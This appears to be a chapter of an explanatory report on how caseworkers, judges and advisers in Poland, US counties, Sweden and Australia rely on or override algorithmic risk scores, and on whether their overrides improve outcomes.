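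ITA's *human in the loop an unreliable protection against algorithmic harms*, a seminar announcement from a technology research institute, describes the Polish findings as evidence of over-reliance. Over-reliance means following a score when the information at hand shows it to be wrong. A low override rate isn't enough to prove this, because the profiles might have been right. It is very unlikely, though, that they were right more than 99% of the time, since the interviews lasted four or five minutes and there was no way to record that someone was homeless. But many caseworkers probably never obtained the information that would have shown a profile to be wrong, so the procedure was more at fault than their reasoning.

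Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling scheme in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which data the scheme could use. The government abolished it the following year.

### Douglas County's recorded meetings

In Douglas County, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings. The county was running a trial in which only randomly chosen teams could see a risk score, so scores were available for only some of the 207 reports discussed.

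The score, from 1 to 20, reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model used 460 pieces of information from child-protection and public-benefit records, but nothing from the new report. The chance of removal was less than 5% for children with scores below 9 and 35% for those with a score of 20.

Teams read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed both. They opened the score only after reaching an initial view. They spent about 12 minutes on each report, more than twice as long as a typical Polish interview.

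When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. The screen showed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams discussed only the rank. They could have chosen a level of risk above which to investigate, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone did.

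Ignoring a middle score can be reasonable. If the score corresponds to about the average risk, it gives the team no reason to move away from that average, so the decision should depend on the new report. But the middle of a 20-point scale is not always the average risk, and a score above the middle is not necessarily a reason to investigate. Without the percentages, the teams could not have known what level of risk a score of 12 represented.

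The teams usually explained away scores that differed from their own judgement. One caseworker admitted being surprised by a score but added, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

In both cases where a score changed the decision, the team had planned not to investigate. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's cuts again. They could have come from scratching, but the caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse. The other report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had decided not to investigate it because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed investigating the new report together with the existing one.

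A regression also showed no significant association between a report's score and whether a team investigated it (coefficient −0.02, p = 0.72). The odds of an investigation were about 2% lower for each extra point, and chance alone would often produce a difference this large. But the sample was small, and the published standard error implies that the odds at a score of 15 could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to about 80% higher than at a score of 5. The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the regression that the scores had little influence.

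### Three kinds of objection

The teams gave three kinds of reason for disagreeing with a score. One was that the model relied too much on the past. In one case, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. A caseworker thought the score "would be a 1" without the family's long record, because the model could not take the injury into account. Another team chose not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

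Caseworkers also thought the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as parents' drinking. In one report, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol".

The third objection was that the model lacked context. Teams decided against investigating four reports because the families were already in contact with social workers or a parent had been referred to a counsellor. In another case they thought allegations against a biological parent had raised the score, although the child was staying with a step-parent.

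Some of these objections are stronger than others when judged by the tests for a good exception, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg. A new injury or a change of household can justify departing from the score because it is relevant and missing from the model. A complaint about how much weight the model gives to alcohol is much weaker, because statistical models are good at weighing recorded facts consistently. A team would need evidence that the weight was wrong, but these teams were guessing.

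Some caseworkers guessed wrong about the reasons for a score. One said a score was low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge. The team could see parents' criminal records, but the model did not use them. The caseworker's conclusion may still have been right, since the model also left out the family's recent troubles. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

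The teams also questioned the scores selectively. The model lacked the new report in every case, but they raised this only when they disagreed with the score. Treating a score that agreed with them as independent support would also mean counting some evidence twice, because the team had just read much of the family history that the model used.

Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance to the tool on principle, but they caution that their results come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated both the tool and its procedures. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have changed how they talked.

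### What separates the two offices

| | Poland | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When the result appeared | Before the caseworker had settled on a profile | After the team had reached a view |
| What happened if nobody objected | The software's profile stood | The team's view stood |
| What disagreeing with the software required | A written reason and a logged change | Nothing |
| Typical time per case | 4 to 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
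| Who decided | One caseworker | A team |

Staff in both offices mostly kept the decision that was already in place. The Polish caseworkers kept the software's decision, giving its result almost full weight, while the teams in Douglas County, Colorado, kept their own and gave the score almost none. Both patterns differ from the experiments in which people gave an algorithm about the same moderate weight every time.

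The two offices differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. The child-protection teams were also making a different kind of decision, weighing possible injury to a child against an intrusive investigation. But the comparison suggests that the same staff can either accept scores or largely disregard them, depending on how the agency sets up their work. The warehouse worker's caseworker will probably keep a preselected "approve" or "refuse" if there are only four minutes to spend on the file. If the caseworker instead reads the letters before seeing the 60% figure, that figure will probably have little effect on the decision.

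### Allegheny County's wrong scores

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score without following it closely. The hotline began to display the score, which ran from 1 to 20, in August 2016. At the highest levels of predicted risk, the software also labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a caseworker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Some scores were wrong because a software fault caused many items in a family's records to be read as zero, so a parent with several earlier reports might appear to have none.

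In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff respond to wrong scores. They compared each displayed score with the one the model should have produced. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in another system.

Caseworkers paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They followed the label less often when it was wrong, investigating 57% of the reports labelled by mistake compared with 66% of all labelled reports.

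The result was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Overall, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones.

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. In the same range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators in Allegheny never see the score, so it can't have directly influenced their decisions.

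Caseworkers could agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one without recognising that the faulty score was wrong. The correct score came from the family's records, which caseworkers could read for themselves, so even someone who never looked at the screen would tend to agree with it more. Since the label did change behaviour, caseworkers most likely used both the score and the records, and reading the records limited the damage when the score was wrong.

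De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was a key factor, and that it also helped that staff had learned to do the job without a score. They could not test either idea because they studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions. But their results show that requiring a supervisor's approval does not always lead staff to agree with the software as often as they did in Poland. Allegheny's caseworkers faced that requirement and still closed about a third of the reports that the software had marked for investigation.

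The caseworkers were much worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the top of the score range, they investigated reports whose scores were too high about as often as reports with correct scores. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found the same imbalance over a longer period. After adjusting for the details of each case, they found that a score that was too low was associated with a 12-point increase in the chance of an investigation, and one that was too high with a decrease of about 4 points. They suggest that staff would rather investigate unnecessarily than miss a child in danger, and that overestimates may be harder to spot.

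If benefit caseworkers are similarly cautious, they might leave a wrongly high fraud score uncorrected. Innocent claimants could then rely on the human check less than the agency could. No study has tested this in a benefits office.

### Experienced and newer caseworkers

An office might lose its ability to notice bad scores as the staff who remember working without scores leave. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 experienced caseworkers, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, with 16 who had started later. Another 49 caseworkers worked temporarily or occasionally.

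Newer caseworkers' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than experienced caseworkers' did. When the score was 10 points higher, experienced caseworkers were about 8 percentage points more likely to investigate an otherwise similar report, and newer ones were about 11 percentage points more likely. Experienced caseworkers also investigated more reports at almost every score. Temporary staff gave the score about as much weight as experienced caseworkers did, so long service alone doesn't explain why some staff followed it less closely.

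Newer staff showed no sign of handling the fault worse than others. When a score without the mandatory label was too low, the chance of an investigation rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in all three groups. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points, but they don't support the fear that people who have always worked with a score stop reading the file.

The comparison can't separate the effect of years in the job from that of having worked without the tool. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which might explain part of the difference in the groups' investigation rates. Cheng and Chouldechova stress that they measured how closely decisions followed the score and had no good way to judge which decisions were better.

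### How Allegheny's screen has changed

The county corrected the fault in February 2019 and has since redesigned the tool, which now predicts only removal from home. In an April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it had dropped the other original prediction, whether someone would report the family again, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

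When the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a report a score of 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household, the caseworker sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. When the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven, the caseworker sees "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects closing the report. Supervisors can change either selection, and the department says they do so regularly. Allegheny County's public page on the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use.

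The earlier findings may not hold under this design. Staff were best at catching reports with wrongly low scores, but at the time a low score left the decision open. It can now preselect closure, as the Polish software preselected a profile. The department's review also cites interviews in which some caseworkers reported pressure to follow the tool or reluctance to do the extra work of disagreeing, much as Polish caseworkers did. But supervisors' regular overrides suggest that the preselected choice is far from automatic.

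### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate does not show which recommendations caseworkers overrode. A low rate is therefore not reliable evidence that they rubber-stamp the software's results, and a high rate is not reliable evidence that they think for themselves or are too stubborn to take advice. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 benefit claims, the software recommends the wrong result on 100 claims in each office, and each office overrides 60 recommendations. If one office overrides only wrong recommendations and the other only correct ones, both have an override rate of 6%, but the first ends up with 40 wrong results and the second with 160.

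| | Override rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Office A | 6% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Office B | 6% | 10 | 50 | 140 |

Office A has removed 40 errors and Office B has added 40, although their override rates are the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues could learn more than an override rate from Allegheny's records because the fault let them compare cases with correct scores to cases with incorrect ones. Most agencies don't know which of their recommendations are wrong. Even in Allegheny, a "correct" score was only the one the model should have displayed, and it could still be a poor guide to what would happen to a particular child.

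The override rate also depends on how confident the recommendations are. If the model is calibrated, officials used to refuse 40 of every 100 claims that score 60%. When a rule recommends approving all such claims, caseworkers who decide as before will override it 40% of the time. For claims that score 98%, they will override it 2% of the time. An override rate of 1% would therefore be unremarkable in the 98% group, but in the 60% group it would mean that caseworkers had begun to approve almost everyone, including many people they would once have refused. Among claims that score 20%, the rule recommends refusal, and officials used to approve 20 of every 100. With the same override rate, caseworkers would approve only one, so about 19 people who would previously have been approved would be refused.

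Caseworkers can set aside a tool's result without this counting as an override. The Douglas County score came with no recommendation to override, though teams repeatedly set the score aside. In Poland, a caseworker who chose an answer to get a particular profile effectively overruled the software, but this appeared in the records as agreement.

Caseworkers may also override a recommendation when they accept the prediction behind it. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) examines how caseworkers assign unemployed people to programmes when an algorithm makes recommendations based on their risk of staying unemployed. The people at greatest risk may not be the ones a programme would help most, so a caseworker might agree that someone is very likely to stay unemployed and still have a good reason to give the place to someone else.

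## Do human overrides improve decisions?

An override improves a decision if it leads to a better result than the software's recommendation would have. Only one of the two decisions takes effect, so researchers have to estimate what the other would have led to. The best studies have conflicting results. In a Colorado child-protection trial, teams that saw an algorithm's score seem to have done at least as well as the score alone would have. In Swedish employment offices and an American bail court, most officials who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have.

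### Why overrides are hard to judge

Suppose software recommends approving 1,000 claims, and caseworkers refuse 200 of them. The agency later reviews the 800 awards and finds that 72 (9%) went to people who didn't qualify. Nobody reviews the 200 refusals. Some refused claimants appeal, but they may have stronger claims than those who don't.

The 9% could come from skilled overrides or from useless ones. If 150 of the original 1,000 claimants didn't qualify, the caseworkers kept out 78 of them, far more than they would have by refusing people at random, although they also refused 122 people who did qualify. If only 90 didn't qualify, the caseworkers kept out 18, or 9% of the people they refused, and could have done as well by picking 200 names at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes get recorded.

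One solution uses the differences between lenient and strict officials. Suppose the agency assigns claims at random, so that every caseworker gets equally strong claims on average. Among caseworkers who approve 80% of claims, 9% of awards are wrong, and among those who approve 90%, 12% are wrong. If the trend is linear, 15% of awards would be wrong for a caseworker who approved everyone. About 150 of the 1,000 claimants therefore didn't qualify, and the caseworkers did better than chance because fewer than 15% of their awards were wrong.

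Researchers can use the same method to test a stricter version of the software, which approves only the 800 highest-scoring claims, by repeating the calculation on those claims alone. If the line now ends at 6%, the software would have made 48 wrong awards, compared with the caseworkers' 72. The method's main weakness is that it assumes a straight line. Few officials approve everyone, so the trend could curve beyond the data.

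Other methods avoid the extrapolation but have their own limits:

- **Outcomes recorded either way.** Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. But an investigation may itself have prevented an injury.
- **Similar cases.** Researchers can compare two people with nearly identical records whom officials treated differently. But the official may have had a good reason that isn't in the records.
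- **Random assignment of the score.** Researchers can show the score for some cases and hide it for others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first such trial with risk scores for judges deciding on release before trial.

A trial that compares people's decisions with and without a score shows whether the score helps them decide better. To test whether their overrides improve on the score, a trial must also leave some cases to the algorithm alone, which the law often forbids.

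### The Colorado trial

The strongest trial so far ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose which families' risk scores child-protection teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

Like the one in Douglas County, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home. It summarised past records, nearly all of which the teams could look up themselves, but did not use the new report. Teams of about five people heard the report read aloud, could then check the score, and discussed the case until they all agreed. They didn't have to check the score, but did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

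Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score. Yet children whose scores were available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 for the other children.

The 21% fall in admissions is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068 and a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children whom the authorities removed from home and other children. All six components fell. But Grimon and Mills had preregistered only the components, not the formula for combining them, and a simpler count of visits gave p = 0.10.

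The score seems to have helped teams choose which families to investigate. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams didn't have it. The investigators weren't told the score, so it probably didn't make them look harder. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm when teams had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this estimate is less certain.

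Better choices may not explain the whole improvement, however. About 70% of children were not investigated, so a fall of 0.06 among them lowers the average for all children by 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk initially, so the children whom teams investigated instead must have been at risk of that harm. For the overall average to fall by 0.05, the investigations would have had to prevent all of that harm and slightly more. The margins of error allow for this, but the true effect is probably smaller than the headline figure.

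### What the teams did with the score

The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, whether or not they could see the scores. This can be sensible, because 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might add little. So the similar lack of a link between scores and investigations in Douglas County doesn't prove that the scores had no effect there.

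When the score was available, teams' meeting notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for how the new report fitted into it.

Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. The trial can't rule out that a score that only reminded teams to be careful would have had a similar effect.

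### Would the score have done better alone?

State law didn't allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide. A child with no history must be investigated after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, even if the score is low. So Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the children whose teams had no score and divided them into four groups:

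| Team's decision | Algorithm's choice | How the researchers estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Used the recorded harm |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | Used the recorded harm |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Subtracted a range of possible benefits from a visit |

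The assumption in the third row, that every investigation the algorithm would have skipped was unnecessary, favours the algorithm. Even so, children did slightly better when teams had the score than under the simulated rule, unless investigations have implausibly large benefits. The difference was well within the margin of error.

The paper's abstract concludes that people with the algorithm "would outperform" automation, which is a stronger claim than the estimate supports. The simulation favored the algorithm, so teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, but nobody knows by how much. The algorithm was also weak, because it used no information from the new report. A model that used the report might do much better.

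The researchers also asked whether the agency should have required an investigation whenever a child scored 20. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped before the tool was introduced, but would have added little afterwards. Leaving every decision to the score would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

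The trial isn't fully independent of the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose research centre built the tool, also leads the research programme that includes the trial.

### Similar tools in other counties

Other studies of similar tools have found less. Grimon and Mills describe a smaller trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), which appears to be the source of the Douglas County recordings. Discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial couldn't establish whether children were safer. COVID disrupted it. It also randomised teams by day instead of randomising families, so a family reported several times could have its score shown on one occasion and hidden on the next. This blurred the comparison, because most reports concern families who have been reported before.

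Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large western US county where, because of a software quirk, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They analysed about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a report. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to choose a less intrusive form of investigation. It made no clear difference to decisions on higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

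This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. The researchers had no precise record of which earlier meetings were in the morning, so they couldn't properly check how much the teams had differed before the tool arrived.

Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the score predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. This is a poor test of the teams, because the model was built to predict removals, while the teams were deciding whether a new report needed a visit. The Colorado teams did well when judged by hospital records, without following the score closely.

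### Highest risk or greatest benefit

People who disagree with a risk score may have a goal other than helping those at highest risk. Suppose an employment office has one place on a training course. Anna has a 20% chance of finding work without it and a 25% chance with it. Ben has a 50% chance without it and a 70% chance with it. Anna is at higher risk of staying unemployed, but the course would raise Ben's chance of finding work by 20 percentage points and hers by only 5.

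Rambjer expresses the choice as a weighted sum:

value of giving someone the place = weight on need × risk of staying unemployed + (1 − weight on need) × gain from the course

Anna gets the place if all the weight is on need, and Ben gets it if none is. They tie when the weight on need is one third, because both then have a value of 0.30. Choosing that weight is a policy decision, and a more accurate risk model wouldn't settle it.

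Ranking people by their risk of not finding work without help puts those who would gain most from a course first only if people at higher risk always gain more. Earlier studies tend to find larger gains for people at higher risk, but most compare broad groups, so many individuals may still gain less than others at lower risk. To rank people by gain, an agency needs to know how each person would do both with and without the course, and its records show only one of the two.

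The choice arises only for things that agencies ration, such as training places and staff time, and not for entitlements.

### Sweden's employment service

Sweden's employment service is supposed to prioritise people at risk of long-term unemployment and also to raise employment overall, and these goals can conflict. Its tool addresses only the first goal. It uses 26 facts to predict whether a person will find work without help within six months, then recommends either independent job-seeking or a programme such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score behind it.

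Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers on people who became unemployed in 2022. Job-seekers booked a time online, and the system assigned a caseworker more or less at random, so Rambjer could compare lenient and strict caseworkers.

Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. The rate was 9% when the tool recommended independent job-seeking and 54% when it recommended a programme. The 54% figure probably overstates how often they disagreed with the tool. The data had no single record of the decision, so Rambjer often inferred it from whether the person started a programme within three months. If someone found a job before a programme began, their case could therefore count as an override even if the caseworker had agreed with the tool.

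The overrides made the service worse at targeting risk. If caseworkers are good at spotting people who need no help, many of those they leave to look for work alone should find it. Compared with choosing people at random, the tool's recommendations would have raised the share of this group who found work within six months by 1.8 percentage points. The caseworkers' choices raised it by only 0.5 points. (One sentence in the paper says they did worse than random choice, but its results table shows they did better.) Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool.

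The agency had already lost some accuracy by varying the cut-off for a programme according to how long someone had been out of work. Without that adjustment, the tool's ranking would have beaten random choice by 2.8 points. The caseworkers' overrides therefore reduced this advantage by 1.3 points, and the agency's cut-offs reduced it by about one.

So far, caseworkers' overrides seem to have neither improved accuracy about risk nor directed programmes to people who would gain more from them. If caseworkers had given up some accuracy to achieve larger gains, overall employment should have risen. Instead, going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share of job-seekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the estimated loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but that estimate covers fewer than half of the job-seekers.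 Some benefits could appear later still, because people often search less for work while they are on a programme.

The tool recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure, that difference was larger than the groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it by assigning 15% of immigrants and 13% of Swedish-born people, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment fell among Swedish-born people and showed no clear change among immigrants.

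In a related project on the same tool, Rambjer and Peter Fredriksson also examine whether caseworkers do better or worse than the tool for different groups. The published project description gives their questions and method but no results.

### Which Swedish overrides worked?

An average can hide good overrides among bad ones. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search help. The table shows the percentage of people who found work after caseworkers left them to search alone, compared with an estimated 56% of job-seekers in general.

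| Reason for the override | People | Share in work within six months, compared with job-seekers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
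| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

A job that starts next month is decisive information that the tool lacks, like Professor Glotz's broken leg. Caseworkers' general impression that someone would find work also had some predictive value. Poor prediction therefore can't explain the whole loss, although only a few dozen caseworkers gave that reason.

Not all of the low figures further down the table represent mistakes. The agency's guidelines exclude people who sit on a company's board or already get help elsewhere, so a caseworker who turns them down is applying a rule rather than making a forecast. Cases where job-seekers declined a programme are harder to judge, because caseworkers have to consider their wishes but can insist that they take part, and few of these people found work on their own.

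Caseworkers who outperformed the tool overrode it less often than their colleagues and were no more experienced. Their clients also found work more often, but this is partly because Rambjer counted caseworkers as outperforming the tool when more of the clients who were left to search alone found jobs.

### Bail judges

In bail decisions, risk and benefit are much more closely linked. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the algorithm estimates the risk of misconduct if the defendant is released. Detention prevents that misconduct, so detaining the highest-risk defendants prevents the most. If a judge's overrides match risk poorly, the judge can't easily defend them as a better way to prevent misconduct.

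Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* developed the method that Rambjer later used in Sweden. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The pretrial decisions came from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

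The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that adding extra information about cases to a statistical model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The successful judges seem to have used that information more consistently. The study included only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people.

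With so few cases each, some caseworkers with no special skill will look excellent in any one year by luck. If a caseworker decides 50 cases and half turn out well, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Rambjer allowed for this by pulling each caseworker's estimate towards the average, more strongly for those with fewer cases. An agency that wants to learn from its best overriders should also check whether they still do well on new cases.

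### College advisers

Researchers can instead test only whether officials use information that an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Georgia State University, where a programme combined intensive advice with software that flagged students at risk. Advisers logged what they did in each meeting, choosing from 20 actions such as recommending a schedule or referring a student to career counselling.

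The researchers paired students who had nearly identical records, then swapped the advisers' actions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeated this many times. For example, an adviser might have recommended a schedule to only one student in a pair. If the adviser chose between them arbitrarily and the advice has no effect, the swapped data should match the students' later results about as well as the real data do. A better match in the real data means that the adviser knew something the records didn't show, that the advice changed the result, or both.

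Five of the 20 types of action passed the test, and they made up 67% of everything the advisers did. The researchers call these actions "potentially expertly targeted". The qualifier matters because students who ask for a schedule may already intend to come back next term, whatever the adviser recommends. Three of the five were associated with lower grades, either because advisers had spotted students in trouble or because the advice didn't help. The advisers' notes support the first explanation, since they mention money problems and family circumstances, among other things.

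The test was also easy for advisers to pass. The researchers matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as their school grades. An adviser could therefore pass by noticing that a student had failed two courses last term, information that any algorithm with up-to-date data would also have.

The programme as a whole raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but ten other institutions tried it without significant gains. No students received help chosen by the algorithm alone, so the study can't show whether the advisers improved on the algorithm's choices. The study does make it plausible that conversations give officials useful information missing from the database.

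### When people add value

These differences fit the findings of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were already better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This comparison is demanding because a person can decide better with an algorithm than without one and still do worse than the algorithm alone.

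People also need to know where they have an advantage over the algorithm. The Colorado teams knew that the score summarised the past and left out the new report, so their job was clearly to assess that report. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of the model may even help when people make the final decision. Swedish caseworkers, by contrast, saw a recommendation without the score behind it, so they could not easily tell a confident recommendation from a borderline one.

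Feedback may matter too, although none of these studies tested it. A Swedish caseworker who sends someone to a programme hands the case to a local office, and a job-seeker who needs another meeting sees whichever caseworker is free. Caseworkers have little chance to find out whether an override worked, so one who overestimates a programme's effects could keep doing so for years. The Colorado teams didn't necessarily get better feedback, but they discussed each case together, so colleagues could challenge a weak reason before the team acted on it. However, Grimon and Mills found no clear evidence that larger teams prevented more harm.

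These studies measured hospital visits, jobs, misconduct before trial and students' results, but not whether officials gave people what the law entitled them to. If the caseworker refuses the warehouse worker's claim and she never appeals, no later event will show whether the refusal was right. To find out, the agency would need someone to decide her claim again from the evidence, without seeing the score or the first decision.

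## How does a predicted rate turn into the decision?

An agency can introduce a score as advice and find a few years later that it determines the outcome of most claims, although nobody chose to automate them. A series of ordinary choices about screens, workloads and letters can cause this.

### From 60% to a refusal letter

The agency might first set a cut-off. If the software recommends approval only at 70% and above, the warehouse worker's 60% appears on the screen as "refuse", even though officials approved most earlier claims like hers.

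The agency then asks caseworkers to explain in writing why they are departing from a recommendation, but lets them accept one with a click. The written reason helps a supervisor check the departure, but nobody has to explain why an accepted recommendation was right.

Workload determines how many files a caseworker reads. Imagine a caseworker who has 450 minutes for 20 claims, and who needs 10 minutes to accept a recommendation or 35 to read a whole file. They have time to read 10 files, and must accept the software's recommendation on the other 10 claims. If they depart from the recommendation in half of the files they read, and need another 15 minutes to justify each departure, they can read only seven or eight.

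Managers may also track how often staff agree with the software, which penalises those who read claims carefully. If the software makes the same recommendation for every claim that scores 60%, a caseworker who approves 60% of them will often disagree with it and look unreliable.

Finally, the software drafts the decision letter from the score: "Compared with similar claims, yours is unlikely to qualify." The claimant can't tell which legal criterion she failed or what evidence would have helped, so she has little to put in an appeal.

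This sequence combines steps from different settings, and a real agency may take only some of them. Caseworkers in Polish job centres had little time and had to give reasons only when they changed a result, which they rarely did. The evidence on staff targets comes from American health insurance, and the evidence on letters comes from Sweden.

### Robodebt: a yearly average used as a fortnightly fact

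Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency treats an average as a fact about a person, although it used no predictive model. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme, and the government began it in 2015 as a budget measure. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010-11 financial year.

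People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age explains that the department took pay data from the tax office and averaged each person's total for the year. If this average was higher than the income someone had reported while on benefits, the department could conclude that it had overpaid them.

An invented example shows the error. A student works full-time for 10 fortnights, earns A$1,560 in each, and claims no benefit. For the other 16 fortnights of the year, she has no work and claims a benefit. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is A$15,600, an average of A$600 a fortnight.

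| | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,560 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | Not claiming | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claiming | A$400 |

Averaging produces an apparent overpayment of A$200 in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$3,200 in total, although she owes nothing. If the year was 2010-11, she would need payslips at least four years old to prove it.

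Averaging works for some people. Someone who earns A$600 every fortnight gets the same result with or without it. So does someone on benefit all year who earns A$400 and A$800 in alternate fortnights, because the higher benefit in one fortnight balances the lower benefit in the next. A department that tested averaging on people with steady jobs could easily have concluded that it was sound. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that the method in effect assumes stable earnings all year. This is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time hours, and particularly of students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

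British payroll data can be used to adjust Universal Credit awards because the legal definition of earnings follows it. The Australian tax data could be just as accurate and still give the wrong answer, because it measured annual income and the benefit depended on fortnightly income. A gap between the annual and fortnightly figures was a fair reason to ask someone for payslips, which would have been using the data for triage. But the department calculated the debt from the annual income averaged across fortnights. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology" for determining entitlement.

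The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. Not everyone paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It also reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

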